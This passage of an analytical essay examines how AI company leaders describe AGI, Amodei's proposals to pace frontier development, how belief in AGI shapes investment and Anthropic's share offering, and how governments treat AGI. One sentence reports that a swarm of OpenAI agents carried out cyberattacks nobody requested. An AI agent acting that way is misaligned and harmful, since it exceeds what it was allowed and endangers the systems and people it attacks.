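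Some of the evidence for this operation is shaky. Barkett quotes Amodei as calling such thinking "quasi-religious", but Amodei's phrase in the 2024 essay is "essentially religious terms". He uses "quasi-religious" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), for a way of thinking about AI's risks that he calls "doomerism". The misquotation hardly changes the meaning, but the Altman example is a bigger problem. Barkett says that both essays open with self-exemption, but the sentence quoted from Altman comes past the middle of his essay. In it, Altman warns that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story", which admits a risk but doesn't disclaim the role of prophet.

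Teleological naturalization means presenting the result of particular people's decisions as where history was heading anyway. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then describes "the path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination were already set. He also sums up the recent history of AI as "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that this phrase leaves out the companies and investors who chose to bet on the method. But Altman includes some of them in his next sentence, where he adds that "we dedicated increasing resources to it".

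Amodei's version is about morality as well as technology. He argues that ordinary intuitions about fairness lead to democracy and the rule of law if people follow them far enough, and that AI could get humanity there sooner. Barkett thinks this makes opposition to AI look like a moral error. Amodei is more direct in the list at the start of the essay, where he writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything.

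In a qualified acknowledgment, the writer admits a problem and immediately explains why the hopeful conclusion still holds. Altman, for example, expects AI to change the labor market significantly, in both good and bad ways, but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter would find our prosperity unimaginable. Barkett objects that this comparison makes a worried worker look like someone who can't yet see what is coming.

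The last operation, implicit indispensability, is to describe a future that people can't reach without the company, while never presenting the company as a business. It relies largely on the word "we". When Altman writes that "we will solve the remaining problems", he could mean humanity or OpenAI. Amodei names Anthropic three times in the main text of his essay and again in the acknowledgments, not just twice as Barkett says. Barkett also says that neither Altman nor Amodei mentions the commercial side of AI, but Amodei says that "powerful market forces" drive its development. Amodei doesn't discuss Anthropic's revenue or investors, though, so a weaker version of Barkett's point is still correct.

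In Barkett's view, these operations together lead to foreclosure, the narrowing of debate so that people never consider alternatives to the expected future. Both essays present the world's poor as people AI will help, but not as people who might decide what to build. The criticism fits Amodei's passage on "the opt-out problem" especially well. There he worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits, and compares them to the anti-vaccine movement. He opposes coercing them and hopes that better public understanding of science will help, but he doesn't consider that some of them might have good reasons to refuse.

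### Why two rivals might write alike

OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and their leaders have different public styles and views of risk, so they have reasons to offer the public different futures. The leaders' essays still share a structure, and Barkett infers that something about the companies' common position produces it. Both companies are building a technology with enormous commercial stakes and few rules, while the public is suspicious of their motives. Essays with this structure make the companies' authority over the technology look natural.

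Two essays are not much evidence for such a general claim. Barkett concedes that imitation, coordination or market pressure may explain part of the likeness, and that the study has no contrasting case, because no other company is in quite the same position. Barkett defines that position by a strong emphasis on safety, an interest in policy, work at the technical frontier, and claims about the fate of civilization. But those claims are part of the writing that the position is supposed to explain. Reading people who expect the same future but don't run a company would be a better test. If university professors used the same four operations, the position of AI companies could hardly be the cause.

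Altman and Amodei are also less independent than the argument requires. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and he published his essay after Altman's. AI executives also respond to one another. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, did not. A theory about position would predict roughly this split, but the speed of the agreement also suggests that rivals can easily reach a common view by copying one another.

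A simpler explanation is that both men were talking to investors. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler considered several possible motives for Altman's essay, including helping to close a funding round of more than $6 billion. On this view, talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high and talk of curing disease keeps regulators friendly.

Barkett accepts this reading but considers it incomplete, because it assumes that chief executives choose their words to serve interests they already have. Barkett thinks the words also help create the interests. An executive who writes as the steward of humanity's technological future helps make stewardship a role that someone can hold, and then has a stake in holding it. Disclosure rules might be enough to counter the essays if they are only public relations, but if they create authority, Barkett would rather have public forums in which companies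 must argue as businesses with interests of their own, on equal terms with everyone else.

Anthropic has since had to do a little of this, because it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026 and a company that does so must tell buyers about its business and its risks. Less than two weeks later, Amodei published another long essay on AI and humanity, so disclosure to investors doesn't seem to discourage such essays. That fits Barkett's account, but it also fits the simpler one, because an executive with thousands of new shareholders has good reason to keep talking to them.

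### What OpenAI tells the public

In *The Power of Inevitability*, a larger study of OpenAI alone, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2026) examined 44 texts, including the company's own communications, media appearances and press coverage. They found four main themes: national security, a contrast between "freedom" and "openness" and the threat of superintelligence, OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a commercial company, and AI as a solution to global problems.

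According to one analysis, OpenAI describes AGI as both inevitable and potentially dangerous, and the two claims are more useful to the company together than either would be alone. If AGI were harmless, it wouldn't matter much who built it, and if people could prevent it, they might decide that nobody should build it. Making both claims lets OpenAI argue that the public needs a responsible developer and offer itself as one. The company also calls for regulation and democratic oversight while presenting itself as an authority on how to govern AI.

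This larger set of texts supports what Barkett says about inevitability and indispensability, but suggests a correction on commerce. Barkett finds that Altman and Amodei keep commerce out of sight, whereas OpenAI's turn to commerce is one of the main themes here. Perhaps executives leave business out of visionary essays because that is the convention of the genre, while their companies discuss it freely elsewhere. However, journalists wrote part of the material and may have chosen to emphasize the subject themselves.

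### Whether the method can fail

Barkett's categories seem to fit almost anything an executive might write. Because they lead to the same verdict whatever a text contains, we can't learn much about the text from applying them. If Amodei disclaims prophecy, that counts as self-exemption, and otherwise he is prophesying. Admitting a risk counts as qualified acknowledgment, and admitting none counts as plain optimism. Mentioning Anthropic often would count as self-promotion, while mentioning it rarely counts as implicit indispensability.

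Barkett anticipates part of this objection and proposes a test. An ordinary hedge narrows the claims that follow, introduces real alternatives, or still affects the argument by the end. Barkett applies the test to the list of disclaimers at the start of Amodei's essay and finds that the rest of the essay is no narrower or more uncertain than it would have been without them. Nobody can check that comparison, since no version of the essay without the disclaimers exists. But the test is a good one, and it works better on a later passage, where Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve.

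The factors are the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from human society, and the laws of physics. For example, cells grow at their own pace, and no amount of intelligence makes it possible to predict a chaotic system far ahead. Barkett grants that this is a real analytical effort but argues that it mainly makes Amodei's optimism look like the result of careful reasoning.

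The clearest case is a passage on the speed of biology, where Barkett quotes Amodei's guess that AI could make major discoveries at least 10 times as fast, and his openness to the "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Barkett ends the quotation just before Amodei says that he is "very skeptical" of getting 100 years of progress in one year, and leaves out Amodei's reason, which is that some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

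The two statements are compatible if progress is uneven, even though 1,000 years of progress in ten years averages 100 years of progress per year. The limiting factors do shape the prediction. They rule out its fastest version, because in the first year even brilliant researchers would mostly be waiting for cells to grow and equipment to arrive. But they could run a huge number of projects at once, and many of these could produce results together some years later.

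Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because economies depend so much on human institutions. He calls 20 percent annual growth in poor countries a "dream scenario" that won't happen by default, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He is even more doubtful about politics. He introduces the phrase "eternal 1991" as the best result of a strategy that would be very difficult to carry out, and says elsewhere that the triumph of democracy is "perhaps not even likely". Barkett, however, presents the phrase as a prediction that liberal democracy will triumph permanently.

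Barkett's criticism is stronger where it concerns the starting point, because none of the five factors bears on whether powerful AI will arrive. Amodei assumes that it will for the sake of the essay. His figure of 10 times is also, as he says, a guess. He reasons that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that a small number of people make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. He infers that more talent would speed them up a great deal, but a biologist could dispute this argument.

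The study also has no evidence about readers, so, as Barkett accepts, it can't show that the vision has become stable. At least some early readers were unimpressed. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) answered Altman's prediction of "massive prosperity" by noting that AI still made things up and cost a great deal to build and run. Siegler called the essay's promises grandiose and vague. Both cover technology professionally and may be harder to persuade than most people, but their reactions are a reminder that an executive can perform a vision in public without anyone adopting it.

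### Amodei's call for a slower pace

According to Barkett, futures in which AI develops at a different pace or under different governance "simply do not appear" in the 2024 essays. This is nearly right. Amodei did want to slow AI down in 2024, but only in rival states, by blocking or delaying their access to chips. For everyone else, he wrote in a footnote that the pace he described was probably close to the limit of what society could absorb. Barkett attributes the pattern to the companies' position rather than anyone's personal style and so expects it to persist, which we can check against Amodei's later writing.

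These descriptions had changed little by early 2026. In January, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He argued that AI was moving fast and that politics had to catch up.

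By September, Amodei was treating the speed of AI development as something people could choose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior.

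In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposals that would restrict companies most. The government could stop a company from training or releasing a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company with a significantly more capable model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models.

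Anthropic took some smaller steps without waiting for a law. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that 14 days is well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, and interprets the gap as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies.

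The essay is now about a different pace and a different form of governance, so the head of an AI company can evidently write about both. Some of the four operations have fared better than others.

Naturalization, the presentation of AI development as a process outside human control, has become less pronounced. Amodei insists that the risks depend on people's choices, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice". He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he now gives reasons that others can dispute, including that authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland disagrees with him and argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

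The heads of AI companies still present their companies as indispensable, but they now do so explicitly. Amodei writes that Anthropic was founded on the belief that it could reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world without the company. He thinks it can pull competitors toward safer practices more strongly when it is ahead of them. He also says that Anthropic has given up some of its revenue and commercial lead for its mission. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) writes that Amodei presents the company as "a torchbearer of responsible development".

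Self-exemption is clearest in the January essay, where Amodei warned against "doomerism" before describing dangers on the scale of civilization. In 2024 he had instead distanced himself from prophets of salvation. The two essays on pace contain less self-exemption, although in September he recalled that people had accused Anthropic of hype and doomerism.

Qualified acknowledgment is the hardest to judge. Amodei admits serious risks and then concludes, much as before, that the right choices can make them "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and adds that he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This is close to Barkett's idea of a compulsion, although Mowshowitz infers it from the company's strategy, not its rhetoric.

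However, the admission of risk now leads to a delay that Anthropic has already accepted and to a law that would bind the company, so it passes Barkett's own test for a hedge that has some practical effect. The size of that effect is disputed. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's median estimate is that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would postpone it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

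Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the only safe thing to do was stop. After reading the details in November, he changed the 50 to 85 because the proposed slowdown was much smaller than he had assumed.

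A defender of Barkett could reply that Amodei now forecloses a different future by refusing to take seriously the possibility that companies stop. But every proposal leaves something out, so a critic who can choose the missing future afterward will always find one. Barkett avoided this problem by naming pace and governance in advance, and Amodei has since written at length about both.

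## How belief in AGI directs investment

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which then had no commercial product. OpenAI said the money would support its effort to build AGI. Seven years later, AI companies were committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, but they also had paying customers, so it is now harder to tell how much of the money follows from belief in AGI.

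Belief in a technology can attract investment before the technology exists, because a company's price depends on what buyers expect it to earn. Investors buy a stake for its share of future profits, or for the chance to sell it to someone more optimistic. An investor who doubts that AGI is coming can therefore still profit from buying a stake if enough other people become convinced that it is.

### Four kinds of speculation

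Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to make up for the losses. A small chance of an enormous payoff suits such a fund much better than a bank, which gets back only its loan and interest however large the borrower grows. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that these funds speculate in at least four ways.

Investors' speculation is imaginative because they have to picture industries that don't exist yet and tell a story about how a technology will create them. It is financial because they pay for years of losses in the hope of very fast growth. It is technological when nobody has built the product yet. It can also be ethical, though this kind is less familiar. Funds that back projects such as AI safety or space settlement can present themselves as guardians of humanity's long-term survival. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in a 2023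 manifesto. He argued that slowing AI down would cost lives and called the deaths AI could have prevented "a form of murder", which would make investing in AI close to a duty.

A fund that backs a new battery speculates in the first three ways, while one that backs AGI may speculate in all four. Belsunces Gonçalves also claims that vagueness prolongs investment. A narrowly defined technology, such as insulin in the paper's example, has trouble recovering from a failure because everyone knows what it was supposed to do. A company with a broad promise can change its plans and keep its investors, which is one way deep hype could attract money for years.

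The AI Now Institute similarly argues that if AGI always seems close, investors keep paying for the chips and data centers that today's large models need, which favors the few companies that already control them.

The account is plausible, but Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is theoretical and rests on selected statements and documents from prominent people in AI. Belsunces Gonçalves didn't compare companies whose products are vaguely defined with companies whose products are specific, or ask investors why they invested. A researcher could test the claim about vagueness by checking whether funders stay longer, after a setback, with companies that never defined their product. The result is hard to predict because vagueness can also put investors off, and many of them release money in stages as a company meets agreed goals.

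Safe Superintelligence shows that investors will value a company highly before it has any sales. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The company said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. By March 2025 it was worth $30 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the AI Now Institute cites. Its investors had no customer demand to judge it by, and may have been betting on Sutskever's talent or on a larger company acquiring it.

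### How a small chance can dominate a price

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate for any real company. Suppose that a company's ordinary business is worth $0.3 trillion. Investors also see a 5 percent chance that the company will build AGI and earn an extra payoff worth $20 trillion in today's money. If they simply multiply the payoff by its probability, the company is worth

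0.3 + (0.05 × 20) = $1.3 trillion.

Now suppose that something makes them less hopeful, and the chance falls to 2 percent. The value becomes

0.3 + (0.02 × 20) = $0.7 trillion.

If a hypothetical company's ordinary business is worth $300 billion and investors think AGI would add $20 trillion, the company's value depends mostly on how likely they think AGI is. When their estimate drops from 5 percent to 2 percent, the company loses nearly half its value, falling from $1.3 trillion to $700 billion, even if it keeps all its customers. Each percentage point is worth $200 billion, or two thirds of the ordinary business. Investors have no record of past AGIs from which to work out which estimate is closer to the truth.

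A 5 percent chance of the payoff is compatible with Shane Legg's 65 percent chance of Minimal AGI before 2028, because the payoff requires more than AGI. AGI must be possible, this company must be among those that build it, and it must keep the gains. Rivals could force its prices down, or a government could tax the profits or take control. Someone who thought AGI 65 percent likely, and gave the company an 8 percent chance of collecting the payoff if AGI came, would put the overall chance at about 5 percent.

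An observer can't work backward from the $1.3 trillion price alone to what investors believe about AGI. A 1 percent chance of $100 trillion would produce the same price, and an ordinary business worth $1.3 trillion with no chance of AGI would too.

### AGI as a contract term

For several years, the term AGI also had legal consequences. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI gave it rights to use only the OpenAI technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's board, which answered for the company's charitable mission, would decide when AGI had arrived. The arrangement was meant to stop one investor from controlling the most powerful technology OpenAI might ever make. It also made valuable rights depend on a term with no agreed definition, and gave the decision to OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI.

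In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Belsunces Gonçalves takes this as a sign that the economic case for AGI rests more on speculation than on proven abilities. The lawyers may simply have wanted a definition that a court could check. But it is a poor guide to intelligence, because a sufficiently profitable advertising system could meet it, and a machine that matched the best scientists in every field could fail to if nobody found a way to charge for it.

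Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a public purpose against profit. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include systems built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. The announcement didn't define AGI for the panel.

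The panel's role in these payments lasted about six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, though the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. The Decoder reports that the deal eliminated the AGI clause. The immediate cause was apparently OpenAI's plan to offer products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract.

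The clause had been an unusually clear case of institutions acting on AGI before it existed. Its removal could mean that the companies now take AGI less seriously, but companies that thought AGI was close would have an even stronger reason to remove it, because they might soon be in court over what the word meant. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder in OpenAI, so if AGI makes OpenAI more valuable, Microsoft will gain through its shares without a panel having to decide whether AGI has arrived.

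### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its share offering, filed publicly on October 26, contains both grand hopes for AI and warnings of catastrophe. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that an earlier draft predicted AI would affect the world economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet had. In *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, Garfinkle (2026) recounts that in the October version Anthropic writes of an "age of miracles", with benefits ranging from shorter lines at the motor vehicle office to a possible cure for cancer.

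Anthropic's claims about AI that improves AI come closest to the AGI payoff in the illustration. The company tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that using AI to improve AI is the core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't make the plan work. Investors who accept the plan are paying for more than sales of the current models.

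The warnings are just as unusual for a share offering. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the worst accidents. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the section on risks fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic plays the danger down to sound like a normal company. The warnings are restrained by the standards of Dario Amodei, who Nolan notes has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

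These statements may not reflect what Anthropic believes. Companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, since a shareholder would struggle to sue over a loss the company had warned about. American courts also tend to treat vague optimism as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on, so a vague promise about AGI is legally safer than a forecast of AGI revenue for 2029.

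The rules on control are more binding. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An independent trust can generally elect a majority of the directors. On matters put to stockholders as a whole, the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a special share. This resembles ethical speculation, because shareholders fund a project that is supposed to protect humanity, but most of them will have little say in how it does so.

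John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, argues in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026) that only extreme believers would want Anthropic's shares. He thinks the offering makes sense only if the company is about to win a race to build a godlike superintelligence, and he sees no justification for the price if it is merely one of several strong competitors. He also dismissed reports that Anthropic had become profitable and said it wouldn't make that claim in writing, but it did so less than a month later.

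### The size of the bet

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the largest initial public offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The price rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Within a week the shares had fallen below $83 (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above that price, according to *Fortune*.

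At those prices, the whole company's value rose from less than $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in two weeks or less. In the illustration, investors could cause a rise that large by raising their estimate of the chance of the AGI payoff by 3.5 percentage points. They could also cause it by expecting faster sales growth, so the rise doesn't show that they changed their minds about AGI.

Anthropic will spend much of its money on computing power to train new models and run existing ones for customers. Estimates of its commitments vary with what people count: Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing, gives more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, while Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand.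 Anthropic's customers, however, can cut their usage fairly quickly. The minimum payments turn a promise about the future into a contractual requirement.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by an estimated 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, but Epoch AI attributes much of that growth to newer chips and expects it to slow. Spending has grown more slowly than computing capacity because each generation of chips does more work per dollar. Factory output also limits how many chips buyers can get, so the slowdown since 2023 doesn't show that they have become less hopeful.

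### The case for ordinary demand

Customer demand might be a simpler explanation for this spending. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached about $100 billion in annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate of sales) by July 2026. Expert forecasters had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year.

Anthropic's accounts show rapid growth in demand, with revenue rising from $41 million in 2023 to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, then to about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, but still had a small operating loss for the half-year. Most of the much larger net loss of $80.7 billion, which critics cite against the company, came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could convert into shares. As optimism about the company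 raised its value, the value of what it owed those lenders also rose, and it had to record the increase as a loss.

The way customers pay also supports this explanation. According to Huxiu, 83 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from charges based on usage. Spending by existing customers had grown roughly ninefold in a year. A business that pays by usage needs the software to write code or answer letters this month and can stop paying if the results are bad, so it doesn't need an opinion about AGI.

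Anthropic's valuation has roughly followed its revenue. Fortune (2026) puts the valuation at $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion by the following June, a little more than a fivefold increase. The growth rates that Huxiu reports imply revenue of about $3.4 billion in the second half of 2025, so revenue in the next half-year was nearly five times as high. Investors may have applied the old ratio of valuation to revenue to a much larger business, without becoming much more confident about AGI.

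Gruber's claim that only belief in a superintelligence could justify the offering is too strong. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If annual revenue eventually reached $400 billion, Anthropic kept 30 percent of it as profit, and investors paid 15 times that profit, the company would be worth $1.8 trillion without a superintelligence. Revenue would have to grow sixfold and margins improve a great deal, which may not happen. But Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, so an investor could find the growth believable without thinking about AGI.

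The sales explanation also has weaknesses. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Reuters. If large customers are young companies funded by venture capital, some of today's demand also depends on investors' hopes. Other customers may buy AI because they fear falling behind.

Some of Anthropic's largest investors also sell it computing, which gives them a motive to invest apart from belief in AGI or confidence in Anthropic's own sales. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all hold stakes in the company, which has agreed to buy about $270 billion of computing from them. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer can get some of its money back as revenue, whether or not AGI arrives.

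### How to tell belief from sales

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI wasn't selling anything. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, nearly 100 times Anthropic's revenue for that year. Both companies must have been acting on expectations about the future, but they could have expected very useful software without expecting AGI. The investments therefore don't establish that belief in AGI motivated either company.

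How companies use their computing power is more informative. A company that only wanted to serve its present customers would spend little on training new models. According to Garfinkle, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, around 60 percent of its revenue. Competition must explain some of this, because customers leave for better models, but few ordinary businesses put so much of their revenue into the next product. It would help to know how much of the research would pay for itself if models improved for another two years and then stopped. Companies probably calculate this when they approve a data center, but they rarely publish the results.

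Researchers can also study how share prices respond to news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) outlines a study of share prices around announcements of what AI agents can do, to see whether investors revalue the companies whose revenue or costs depend on those abilities. But a better agent makes AGI look closer and also brings in more customers next year, so a rise in the price wouldn't show which of these investors were responding to. News that affects only expectations of AGI or only expected profits would be better evidence. A breakthrough in pure mathematics might make investors expect AGI sooner while adding almost nothing to sales, and a price war could hurt profits without making AGI look any further away.

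Government bonds provide a broader test of whether investors expect transformative AI. If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract their money. Rates should also rise if people expected AI to kill them, since there would be little point in saving for old age. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found instead that long-term rates fell by a total of about 1.5 percentage points around the releases of major models in 2023 and 2024.

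*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces this result for closed models, which their developers keep to themselves. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, rates typically rose by about 0.1 percentage points around a release. The total effect across both kinds is hard to distinguish from zero. Bond markets therefore gave no clear sign that investors expected either abundance or extinction. Belief in AGI could still be a cause of AI spending, because a fairly small group of believers can finance a company without moving the interest rate on American government debt.

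The clearest evidence would come from a period in which sales stalled while models kept improving. Companies building for present customers would then stop ordering data centers, while companies building for AGI would try to continue. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 was not such a period, since revenue still grew by 45 percent in three months. In a stall, the new contracts companies sign would be better evidence than their spending, because some old contracts will oblige them to keep paying whatever they believe.

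## How AGI enters government policy in the United States, Europe and China

Like investors, governments fund AI, but they can also write AGI into law or found a public institute to build it. Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept of an imaginary by comparing how two states treated nuclear power, and later scholars have compared national AI plans similarly. Most of these plans concern AI in general, so to show that AGI in particular matters to a government, a researcher has to find a budget, a public body or a rule that would look different if officials had expected only improvements to existing AI.

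### National strategies before the AGI boom

In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach examined AI policy documents that China, the United States, France and Germany issued before ChatGPT. They treat national AI strategies as a hybrid of policy and persuasion, because governments use them to describe a future while also allocating money and setting rules.

Bareis and Katzenbach found that the governments of the United States, China, France and Germany tell nearly the same story about AI. Each says that AI is coming whatever anyone does and will disrupt the economy and society. Each also says that the nation has a great scientific past, but that its leaders must act because foreign competitors are moving fast. Their strategies differ a great deal. American officials promised prosperity through private enterprise with few regulatory barriers, while China's leaders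 promised an orderly "intelligent society" that the state would govern better with AI's help. France called its strategy "AI for Humanity" and emphasized inclusion and the environment. Germany wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality for its industry. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that once governments invest large sums in a strategy, they help bring about the future it describes and make it hard to change course.

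AGI had little to do with governments' early descriptions of AI as inevitable and as a race between nations. Hardly any official took AGI seriously at the time. A White House report of October 2016 discussed "super-intelligent General AI", but concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". The same language in a 2025 strategy is therefore not, by itself, evidence of belief in AGI.

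### AGI as an American goal

By November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China, had made AGI its main recommendation. It proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Secretary of Defense to give the project the highest priority rating for supplies, which obliges manufacturers to fill its orders first.

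The commission's definition of AGI was inconsistent. It covered systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but also required them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Anyone running a program to acquire AGI would have had to choose between these standards. But the commission can only advise, and a year later Congress had not funded such a program.

President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission also likened the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose was to speed up scientific research. According to the Federal Register's *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Secretary of Energy must run an "American Science and Security Platform" that provides high-performance computing, including the supercomputers of the national laboratories. Existing AI was already helping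 scientists predict the shapes of proteins and search for new materials, so a government could have wanted such a platform even without the idea of AGI.

Congress came closer to acting on AGI the following month, when the defense authorization act for 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee's duties include studying technologies that could lead to AGI, tracking rivals' work toward it, and preparing policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. The Pentagon already had offices to manage the AI systems it was using, so expectations about AGI explain the committee better than current AI does. But the committee's job is to study and advise, which commits the government to much less than a program to build AGI would.

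Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI and security had more immediate consequences. The order (Federal Register, 2026) aims to protect national security and "our global AI dominance", and gives a committee of security officials 30 days to prioritize cyber defense. It also creates a voluntary framework for companies that develop the most advanced models. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency and the Treasury are to devise a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers can ask in advance whether a model still in development is likely to qualify.

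A benchmark measures a model that is at least partly built, so officials can apply it without agreeing on what AGI is. Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on that for as long as their contract depended on the term. The order is good evidence that the government worries about what models can do to computer systems, but weak evidence about whether officials expect machines that match people at everything.

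### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for "SI incidents". Superintelligence normally means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds the best human minds, so the two governments' announcements might at first suggest that they had begun to negotiate about a technology beyond AGI.

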